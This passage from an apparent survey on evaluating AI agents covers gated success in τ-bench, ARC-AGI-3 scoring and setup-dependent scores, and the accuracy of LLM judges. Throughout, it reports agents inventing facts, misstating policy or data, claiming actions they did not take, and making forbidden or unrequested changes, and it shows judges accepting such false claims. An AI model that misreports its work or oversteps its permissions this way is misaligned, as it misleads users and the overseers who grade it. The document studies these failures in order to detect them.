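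Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, report much higher rates. They ran three models four times on each of the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench. A GPT-5 judge then checked whether the agent:

- followed the policy in its actions
- described the policy accurately
- did what it claimed to have done
- reported data correctly
- respected the customer's stated wishes
- answered the customer's questions.

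Each check gives a 1 or a 0, and

gated success = success × (the product of the six checks)

so one violation turns a pass into a fail. Between 27% and 78% of passing runs failed at least one check, depending on the model and domain.

| Model | Retail success | Retail, gated | Airline success | Airline, gated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
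| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 is 7 points ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking on success but 11 points behind on gated success. With gating, GPT-5's retail pass^4, the chance that all four runs succeed, falls from 58% to 24%.

Part of the gap between the two papers comes from what they count. Rabinovich and colleagues count only missing checks before a write, not what the agent tells the customer. In Cao and colleagues' airline runs, only 24% to 35% of the violations were actions that broke the policy, and most of the others were false statements about the policy or the data. Both matter to an airline, but misquoting a refund is usually less serious than cancelling a reservation without permission. The gate treats them the same, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

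Few of the violations seem to be false alarms. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline runs that passed the benchmark but failed the gate, and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They did not do the same for runs that passed both, so the review doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

### Time, money and actions

Evaluators can measure an agent's efficiency in steps, tokens, money or time, and these measures can rank agents differently. In Cao and colleagues' retail runs, GPT-5 took about four times as long per task as Mistral-Large-3 (124 seconds versus 29) but used 20% fewer tokens.

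An agent that solves only easy tasks will look efficient if evaluators average its costs over solved tasks alone. Cost per success avoids this by dividing total spending on all runs by the number of successful runs. An agent that costs $1.00 per run and succeeds half the time costs $2.00 per success, while one that costs $0.60 per run and succeeds a fifth of the time costs $3.00.

A report can also give success and efficiency side by side. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model is better on both measures, but when one agent is more accurate and slower, users have to decide how much the extra time matters.

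ARC-AGI-3 combines the two in a single score. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, from the organisation ARC Prize. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, an agent that completes a level gets

level score = (human baseline actions / agent's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. The baseline is the median number of actions among people playing the game for the first time. (If there are two middle players, the slower one sets it.) Unfinished levels score 0. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The final score is the average over all the games.

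Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. An agent completes the first two in 10 actions each and the next two in 20 each, but never finishes the last. Its game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 32%

even though it completed four of the five levels. If it had needed only 10 actions for each of those four, it would have scored 67%.

Only actions that affect the game count, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience an agent needs, not how much computing power it uses. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human as the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, because in at least one level an early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions.

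A score of 100% is also well above a typical person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Under this formula, levels completed slowly lose many points, while those completed quickly can gain at most 15%.

### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as listed in ARC Prize's *Results*, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

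ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups and reports a similar gap for the previous model, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Without that memory, a model may have to explore the same part of a game again, which uses up actions and lowers its score.

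The setup affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with reasoning set to "none", 34 points higher than on the standard setup with maximum reasoning. OpenAI had already found that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about a sixth.

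ARC Prize now reports both scores, each labelled with its setup, because the standard setup compares models under the same conditions, while the adapted one tests a model with the memory features its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. The technology news site TNW was among those that compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that the lower score came from the standard setup. On that setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

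### When to score the steps

The main reason to score steps is safety. An agent that takes customers at their word will pass as long as the customers are honest, but a dishonest one could get a refund that the policy forbids. A benchmark that scores only outcomes could include dishonest customers, so that a skipped check leads to the wrong final state. This would leave agents free to verify the facts in any way they like, but it requires suitable tasks for every rule. It also can't catch violations that don't change the final state, such as failing to ask a customer for confirmation.

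Step scores also help developers find what to fix. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues reviewed, GPT-5's most common violation was an action that broke the policy. Kimi-K2-Thinking most often misdescribed the policy, and Mistral-Large-3 most often misreported data. Developers can use such findings without including them in the main score.

The case for scoring only results is that agents may find better methods than the designers did. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with the adapted setup used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. A grader that required a human player's moves would have penalised it, whereas counting actions rewards efficiency without requiring particular moves.

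Outcome-only scoring suits puzzles, mathematics and programming in an isolated test environment, where failed attempts do no harm and only the result matters. For work on bank accounts, medical records or customer bookings, graders should also check for forbidden actions and missing authorisation, because some mistakes can't be undone. Tasks on live websites need separate process and outcome scores, since a site can block an agent that has done everything right. Matching an agent's steps against a full reference sequence makes sense only when the task is to follow a set procedure, such as a fixed checklist. If only part of the order matters, such as verifying a customer's identity before issuing a refund, the grader should check only that part.

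## How an LLM judge grades a trajectory

Many benchmarks use LLM judges to grade things that code can't easily check, such as whether a summary is accurate or a web page shows the right product. The grade depends on the evidence the judge receives, the question it has to answer and how its designers combine repeated verdicts.

### What the judge sees

Every judge receives the task. Designers can add other inputs, each of which leaves something out:

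| Input | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | what the agent told the user | whether the answer is true |
| Action log | what the agent clicked, typed or called | whether the actions had the intended effect |
| Agent's reasoning | why the agent acted | mistakes that the agent did not notice |
| Last screenshot | how the run ended | filters, dates and other earlier choices |
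| All screenshots | what appeared on screen | changes to files or settings, or one vital detail among dozens of images |
| End state | files, settings and records after the run | steps that left no trace |
| Policy | the rules the agent had to follow | facts needed to apply the rules |
| Reference answer | one correct result | other correct results, or changes since someone wrote it |

Final answers can contain plausible errors that a judge cannot catch by reading the answer alone. In one run that Rosset and colleagues examined, an agent reported that a new AI model improved a measure of image captioning by 6.2%, but the research paper the agent had opened gave the figure as 2.8%.

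The agent's reasoning can repeat the same mistakes. The judge in *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate graphical interfaces, first lists the text, buttons, prices and other details visible in the screenshots. It accepts the agent's thoughts as evidence only if the screen shows the same information. Cui and colleagues remove the agent's plans and interpretations from the log before the judge reads it, but keep the agent's descriptions of the screen and its actions.

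Leaving out the steps can also make verdicts less stable. Mohammadi reran two judges on 400 support-desk trajectories with a newer version of the software that runs the model. The judge that saw the steps repeated its earlier verdict on 392 trajectories, compared with 289 for the judge that saw only the outcome.

A judge that isn't given the policy may approve a forbidden action, as Im's judge did with the airline cancellation. Reference answers would help, but they are hard to write for live websites. *WebVoyager* (2024) is a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 such sites, and only 22.3% of its tasks have a complete list of correct answers. The rest are open-ended, have too many correct answers to list, or depend on changing information such as ticket prices.

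### What the judge has to decide

The simplest judges give one verdict or score for the whole run. In *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a GPT-5.4 judge scores runs on desktop software from 0 to 1. Other judges grade each rubric item separately, which makes it easier to find the cause of a wrong score.

A judge can also compare two runs and choose the better one. This helps rank agents, but it doesn't produce a success rate, because the better of two runs may still have failed. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests such judges by damaging a correct trajectory, for instance by removing a step, and checking whether the judge prefers the original. It warns that judges can overlook calls to tools that don't exist and wrong values passed to real tools.

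Designers often run a judge several times and take the majority verdict or the median score. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. But errors are rarely independent when the same model reads the same evidence. If the decisive screenshot is missing, all three verdicts may be wrong.

### WebVoyager's judge

WebVoyager's judge makes a single call to a model that can read images, originally OpenAI's GPT-4V. The model receives the task, the agent's final answer and the last *k* screenshots, but no action log. Its instructions include three important rules:

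- The run fails if the agent leaves any part of the task undone.
- If the answer contradicts a screenshot, the judge should trust the screenshot.
- If the answer contains something that no screenshot shows, the judge should believe the answer.

The judge model explains its reasoning and then returns a verdict of success or failure. The third rule helps honest agents whose evidence was off-screen, but also agents that make things up.

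*WebVoyager* compared the judge with human labels on 300 tasks:

| Screenshots | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last 1 | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last 2 | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last 3 | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 |

When given all the screenshots, the judge agreed with the human labels about as well as the human annotators agreed with one another before discussing their answers. However, the agent could take at most 15 steps, so the judge never had many images to read.

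WebVoyager's judge did worse on later agents. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) had human annotators label runs by six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The judge agreed with the annotators on 73.9% of runs with GPT-4o and 78.7% with OpenAI's o4-mini. The main cause was that the judge often accepted invented claims in the agents' final answers. Agreement also fell as runs got longer, and runs by OpenAI's Operator agent often produced more than 100 screenshots.

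Some developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, while the best agent in Xue and colleagues' human evaluation scored 61% on Online-Mind2Web. The lenient judge may explain part of this difference, but WebVoyager's tasks are also easier. A simple agent that ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks.

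WebVoyager's judge remains in use because researchers want to compare new agents with published results. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) gives GPT-4o the last 15 screenshots and the final answer, and averages the success rate over three runs of the judge. Averaging reduces random variation between runs but does not correct any consistent tendency to accept false answers.

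### WebJudge

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to cope with long runs and to avoid relying on the agent's own account. One of their tasks is to find used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 and sort them by highest price. WebJudge grades a run in three steps:

1. A model lists the key points in the task, such as the make of car, the range of years and the sort order.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
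3. The model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full action log, and returns a verdict.

On this task, Operator set the filter to 2001–2012. WebJudge's instructions require filters to match the requested range exactly, so the run should fail even though the results include the cars the user wanted. The instructions list this same error as an example of a failure. This suggests that Xue and colleagues adjusted the judge using some of the runs they later tested it on, which could make its agreement with human labels look too high. A general version of the instructions omits the examples.

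WebJudge agreed with the human labels on 83.6% of runs when it used GPT-4o and 85.7% when it used o4-mini. Even with o4-mini, it was wrong on about one run in seven. An older judge that saw the action log but only the last screenshot agreed on about 79% with either model. WebJudge's advantage was largest on long runs, and its agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

WebJudge overestimated the success rates of all six agents when it used GPT-4o, by an average of 7.8 percentage points, and underestimated all six when it used o4-mini, by an average of 3.8 points. Repeating the evaluation would not have revealed the overestimates, because the success rates measured with GPT-4o had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points over three runs.

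WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because some agents don't give one and others invent facts. It can therefore miss a failure like the one Rosset and colleagues describe, in which an agent found the right page of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave the user the list they had asked for.

WebJudge needs one model call per screenshot and two more for the other steps. To reduce the cost, Xue and colleagues trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to select the screenshots, so only two calls go to a large model. This version agreed with the human labels on 87.0% of runs. On the three agents whose runs they had not used for training, its agreement averaged 86.0%, compared with 84.1% for the o4-mini version.

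### The Universal Verifier

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues published in April 2026, uses the final answer but checks it against the screenshots. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, before it receives any of the run.
2. It scores the rubric using only the agent's text and actions.
3. It rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and selects the most relevant few for each one.
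4. It extracts evidence from those screenshots and removes any conditional criteria that turned out not to apply.
5. It checks the rubric's assumptions against the evidence and scores the rubric again. Where the agent's claims and the screenshots conflict, the screenshots take precedence.
6. It looks for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate, and returns the process score.
7. It decides separately whether the agent achieved the user's goal, and returns the outcome score.
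8. It records what went wrong and at which step.

An early version wrote and scored the rubric in a single call, and tended to choose criteria that matched what the agent had done. Early rubrics also included requirements that weren't in the task. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The run scored 5 out of 9 and failed under that rubric, but scored 5 out of 6 and passed under an improved one.

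Selecting screenshots for each criterion keeps evidence from every stage of a run. One task was to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The early screenshots showed the magazines' recommendations, and the last one showed the purchase. A judge that saw only the last few screenshots could not have checked whether the agent chose the right product.

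The verifier scores the rubric once without screenshots and once with them. Any difference between the two scores marks a claim for closer inspection, which helps to expose invented claims. The verifier also distinguishes between types of missing evidence. An agent may conclude that a business doesn't offer online booking if it has looked through all the relevant pages of the website and found no booking form. But an agent that has to find the top ice hockey team in a conference fails if it checks only one of the two divisions.

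The search for side effects found that an agent asked to compare two shops' delivery options for a car part had also added the part to a shopping cart.

The process score is the agent's share of the points available on the criteria that apply. In one example, the agent had to find the price of a window seat on direct flights between Singapore and Langkawi. It earned 2 of 2 points for searching correctly, 7 of 7 for checking whether direct flights were available and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. Its process score was therefore 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the last criterion would not have applied and the score would have been 9/9.

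Obstacles outside the agent's control, such as a login wall, don't lower the process score as long as the agent reports them clearly. If the agent gets the correct result from another source, it passes on both process and outcome.

The rubric also limits the penalty for a single mistake. One agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and then report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for the choice, but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth. The outcome was still a failure because the user received the wrong answer.

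Grading a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria this way took 65 model calls, without any repeated scoring. WebJudge would need 49 calls for the same run, and WebVoyager's judge would need only one.

### CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues tested the three designs on CUAVerifierBench, a set of labelled runs by Microsoft's small Fara-7B web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs for both process and outcome. External annotators recruited through the company Browserbase labelled another 106, with two people for each run. These are the results for outcome:

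| Judge and model | Kappa (140 runs) | False positives | False negatives | Kappa (106 runs) | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
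| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier had the highest kappa and the lowest false positive rate on both sets, but it rejected about three in ten successful runs. Its process kappas were also the highest, at 0.59 and 0.43, compared with 0.32 and 0.34 for WebJudge with o4-mini and 0.17 and 0.22 for WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o.

The published error rates imply that about 58% of the internal runs succeeded, but only about 17% of the external ones. The Universal Verifier's precision, the share of runs it accepted that had in fact succeeded, was therefore about 99% on the internal set and 64% on the external set.

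The results on the internal set probably make the verifier look better than it is. Rosset designed it over three weeks and 32 experiments, using agreement with those 140 labels to decide which changes to keep. Rosset also led the evaluation. The external set is a better test because its annotators came from outside the team, but the verifier could still influence their labels. They first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then saw its verdict and reasoning and could revise their labels. The results in the table use the revised labels.

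Annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, and 33 of the changes brought them into line with the verifier. On the original labels, the verifier's kappa with the annotators was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators themselves. The verifier also rejected 62% of the runs that the annotators had originally considered successful. Rosset and colleagues' claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with one another therefore holds for the revised outcome labels but not for the original ones.

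Some of the changes were clearly corrections. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly but didn't choose the cheapest car in the results. One annotator passed the run at first and noticed the cheaper car only after reading the verifier's reasoning. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation. They never saw the other judges' reasoning, so the revised labels give the Universal Verifier an advantage in the comparison.

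The choice of judge can change published scores substantially. On WebVoyager's tasks, the benchmark's own judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6% and a GPT-5 agent 90.6%. The Universal Verifier gave them 37.9% and 71.0%, widening the gap between them from 16 points to 33. No human labels exist for these runs, and the verifier's strictness probably explains some of the difference.

### Better design or better model?

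The Universal Verifier used a newer model than the other two judges originally did, which could explain its lead. Rosset and colleagues therefore reran those two judges with GPT-5.2. Both judges produced far fewer false positives but rejected more successful runs, and WebJudge's kappa on the internal set fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its design.

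Their tests of the Universal Verifier with older models partly support this. On the internal set, its agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.53 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge using the same model. With o4-mini it was 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. But the Universal Verifier's false positive rate was 0.36 with GPT-4o and 0.15 with o4-mini. The design improved agreement, but the near-zero false positive rate also required a strong model.

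*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from complex judge designs for phone agents. The study collected 931 human-labeled trajectories and tested six judges, each with five models. Its own simple judge read the action log and up to 48 screenshots in a single prompt. This judge was the most accurate with three of the models, reaching 90.9% with Gemini 3 Flash, and was within 1.2 points of the best judge with the other two. In a separate test, WebJudge scored 3.1 points lower than the simple judge and used 20 times as many tokens.

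The number of screenshots mattered more than the other inputs. With only the last screenshot, the simple judge's accuracy was between 80.5% and 85.5% for the four models tested, and using 48 screenshots added 2.4 to 7.0 points. Lists of the buttons and text on each screen made little difference, and the agent's reasoning helped one model by only about 1.6 points. But when Wang and colleagues kept the total number of pixels the same, 192 small screenshots gave worse results than 48 larger ones.

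These findings show that extra steps can add cost without improving accuracy. They don't directly contradict Rosset and colleagues' results, because the phone study did not test the Universal Verifier. It makes sense for designers to start with a simple judge and well-chosen screenshots, and to add steps only when human labels show that they help.

Comparing designs also requires repeated tests. The Universal Verifier's outcome kappa on the internal set varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with unchanged instructions, so a gain of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

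### Judges that gather their own evidence

Even a judge that reads every screenshot can't see changes that never appear on screen, such as an edited file or a new background process. An agentic judge can use tools to check for them. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao et al., 2024) introduced the idea and tested it on DevAI, a set of 55 programming tasks with 365 requirements. One task requires images with a hidden word, saved at a set resolution in a set folder. A log might show only that the agent ran the script, but a judge with access to the folder can check whether the images are there.

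Three experts labelled the work of three coding agents. Pairs of experts initially disagreed on 10% to 30% of requirements, and the three debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The agentic judge agreed with that consensus on about 90% of requirements, compared with about 70% for an ordinary LLM judge.

A judge that rejected every requirement would have agreed with the experts on 79% of them, so the 90% figure is less impressive than it looks. The baseline is this high because the three agents satisfied only 7%, 29% and 29% of the requirements, when a requirement counted only if its prerequisites were also met.

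*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that the judge cost $30.58 and took about two hours, while the experts cost $1,297.50 and took 86.5 hours. The experts' cost works out to $15 an hour, so the saving would be larger with better-paid experts.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested agentic judges more widely, using 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed each agent's actions to recreate the end state, which the judge could then inspect with tools. For the research tasks, the judge could check the agent's claims on the live web.

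They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of successful runs that the judge accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Tools raised the average F1 of a judge based on GPT-5-mini from 59.0% to 72.4%, and that of one based on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5% to 77.3%. For GPT-5-mini, the gain was 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than 2 on database tasks. Without tools, the GPT-5-mini judge scored lower in each of the three office programs than a judge that accepted every run would have. Half of the office runs had succeeded, so accepting them all would have given an F1 of 67%.

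Tools don't make up for every difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 75.1% without tools, which was higher than GPT-5-mini's F1 with them. When Shi and colleagues tested four more models on part of the benchmark, tools usually helped, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8% to 62.7% with them.

A judge's F1 can also rise even when its false positive rate doesn't fall. On file tasks, tools cut the DeepSeek judge's false negative rate from 30% to 9%, but the judge still accepted about half of the failed runs. On one set of web-research tasks, its false negative rate fell from 49% to 17%, while its false positive rate rose from 21% to 36%. This would be a poor trade-off for a developer who needs to be sure that accepted runs succeeded.

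Most of the DeepSeek judge's errors came from misreading tool output or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence, rather than from failing to use tools. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge found the remaining copies and considered the correct reading of the task, but passed the run because it judged the agent's interpretation defensible. Agentic judges, like ordinary LLM judges, can also be biased toward confirming an agent's claims.

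Allowing more rounds of tool use improved F1, especially when the original limit was low, but more reasoning did not consistently help. The comparisons for individual types of task are uncertain because some types have few trajectories, such as Word, which has only 24.

Giving a judge access to the environment also creates practical problems. Cui and colleagues note that saving a full copy of a computer's state is slow and takes a lot of storage, while replaying an agent's actions may not produce the same result twice. Shi and colleagues therefore excluded office tasks whose end state was unstable and research tasks whose answers changed quickly. A judge may also alter the evidence as it investigates, so Cui and colleagues give theirs read-only access when they want several verdicts on the same end state.

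Their judge uses tools only when it needs them. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these are inconclusive, it opens earlier screenshots, and if it still can't decide, it runs commands or operates the computer. On OSWorld-Verified, the agent took an average of 28.5 steps to attempt a task and the judge took 17.4 to grade the run, which is far more work than a single call to an ordinary LLM judge.

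## How often LLM judges are right

In published tests, LLM judges have agreed with reference labels on from under 60% to over 94% of runs. Part of this range is due to newer models, and the rest is due to the tasks, the evidence the judges received, and how researchers chose and labelled the runs.

### Web agents

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, tested 12 judges on 1,302 trajectories from web agents. The agents used four different models and worked on five benchmarks, with tasks that ranged from online shopping to updating records in office software. Experts labelled each run for success, side effects and repetitive loops. Some judges read the final page as a screenshot and others as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page. These are the results for a selection of judges and for the benchmarks' own code, where recall is the share of successful runs that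 the grader accepted:

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benchmarks' own checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| AER-C, an earlier judge | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge had a precision above 69.8%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The benchmarks' own checks accepted fewer failed runs but rejected 44% of the successful ones. In one WebArena task, the check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave this answer in a full sentence.

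Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, so error rates are a better measure of the graders. On WebArena, the published figures imply that the GPT-4o judge accepted about 24% of failed runs and rejected 11% of successful ones. WebArena's own checks accepted 9% of the failures but rejected 46% of the successes. The experts put the agents' average success rate at 38%, compared with 49% for the judge and 26% for the checks.

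Judges often missed a small detail that decided the result. In one task, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, an agent found the driving time the user wanted, then reported the task as impossible. The judge noted that the time was on the screen but overlooked the wrong report.

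The experts' labels are also uncertain. A second annotator labelled only the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of them. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78 if both annotators marked a similar share of runs as successful. Rosset and colleagues later reread 30 runs that the experts had marked as successful and disputed eight of them, or 27%. They call this a false positive rate, but it is a share of the runs marked as successful, not of the runs that failed. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 14% to 44%.

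Some of these disputes may come from different definitions of success. Lù and colleagues recorded side effects separately, while Rosset and colleagues almost always treat an unrequested purchase as a failure. The judges' precision would be even lower by the stricter standard. If 27% of the labelled successes were really failures, and a judge accepted them as often as it accepted the other labelled successes, a measured precision of 70% would fall to about 51%.

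### Phone agents

The judges in *AgentRewardBench* used models that are now far behind the best. Newer models did better on Wang and colleagues' 931 phone-agent runs, which covered 289 tasks in 59 apps. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, depending on the judge's design and model. A judge that accepted every run would have been right 53% of the time. One design, adapted from *AgentRewardBench*, was 82.8% to 89.3% accurate, depending on the model.

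The judge's design explained 49% of the variation in accuracy, and its model explained 21%. However, two weak designs accounted for most of design's share. One saw only the last screen, and the other split each task into sub-goals and looked for them in a few screenshots at a time. Without these two, design explained 11% and the model 49%. Among runs that nearly every design got wrong, one model mostly rejected successful runs and another mostly accepted failed ones, so changing the model can change the direction of the errors as well as their number.

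The best judge matched Wang and colleagues' final labels on 90.9% of runs, compared with about 94% for a typical annotator. The annotators settled those labels by discussion when they disagreed. The judge's accuracy is higher than the average agreement between two annotators, which was 88.4%, but agreement understates each annotator's accuracy. When two people disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them must match the final version, so disagreement on 11.6% of runs means that each annotator was wrong on about 5.8% of all runs.

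### Tool calls

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested in *AgentJudgeBench* whether judges can check a planned sequence of tool calls. They generated 3,808 workflows for business tasks, each with 8 to 19 available tools and a verified sequence of calls, and wrote easy, medium and hard versions of each request. Five models proposed calls, and six judges scored the calls 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria: the choice of tools, their parameters, their order, and whether the calls covered the whole request. Code calculated a reference score for each criterion from the verified sequence.

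The study's main measure is how close the judge's score is to the reference score:

closeness = 1 − |reference score − judge's score|

If the code gives a plan 0.8 for its choice of tools and the judge gives it 1, the closeness is 0.8. An average closeness of 80% therefore doesn't mean that four in five verdicts were right.

Verma and colleagues report that all six judges fell between 77% and 82% on hard requests without the verified sequence. Their full results range from 69.0% to 84.6% and depend much more on which model proposed the calls than on which model judged them. The averages range from 78% to 80% across the six judges, but from 71% to 84% across the five models that proposed the calls.

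The judges' instructions help explain this. When judges had no reference, the prompt told them to give full marks by default. A judge that always gives full marks has a closeness equal to the calls' average reference score, so the narrow band partly reflects the quality of the calls. Changing the default to 0.5 raised the average by 5.6 points for the weakest model's calls, but by no more than 1 point for the three strongest models' calls.

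The judges also gave the same score as one another more often without the verified sequence (92.6% of the time) than with it (79.1%), because without it they mostly gave full marks. Combining all six judges did not help on hard requests without a reference, where the panel's closeness was 79.5%, compared with 79.8% for the best single judge.

### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

Im's study of customer-service agents shows that an LLM judge can be consistent without being correct. Two agents each attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks three times under each of four sets of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 runs. The main judge, based on gpt-4.1-mini, graded every run twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of runs.

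In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a run that the database check failed. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the check failed, and it failed only 17 of the 1,153 runs that the check passed.

The database check can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs by hand without seeing any grader's verdict. Im weighted these runs to represent all 2,160. The database check agreed with the final labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly 81.8% of the time, and the judge agreed 58.4% of the time. A grader that accepted every run would have agreed 56.8% of the time. These figures imply that the judge accepted about 97% of correct runs and 92% of incorrect ones, giving it a Youden index of only about 0.04.

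In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a change to the database that the policy did not allow. The main judge passed all 11, and still passed 10 when Im gave it complete transcripts. Im then tested two stronger OpenAI models, with and without the written policy. All the judges in this table received complete transcripts:

| Grader | Agreement on task success | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
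|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Database check | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

The policy made almost no difference to the two weaker models. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered correct in every respect. Whatever the reason, a judge that fails most correct runs is of little use for measuring success. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been penalising mistakes that the agent later corrected, which the annotators had agreed to overlook because they judged compliance by the final state.

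The simple rule, which compares expected changes with actual ones, also caught all 11 without calling a model. But it used an answer key showing which tasks called for a change, information the judges did not have. Im also counted a change as forbidden only if the task had not called for one, so the rule could not have missed any of the 11.

The annotators faulted the agent's decision to change the data or leave it alone in 53 runs, and this full set is a harder test for the rule. The database check caught 40 of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the rule caught 24. In 25 of the 29 runs the rule missed, the agent made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

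The rule would still take little compute to run alongside a judge in a real service, if someone had specified which types of request should lead to a change. The case against judges is less general. Im used three models, all from OpenAI, which has since released stronger ones. The result for forbidden changes is also based on only 11 runs.

### When agreement looks almost perfect

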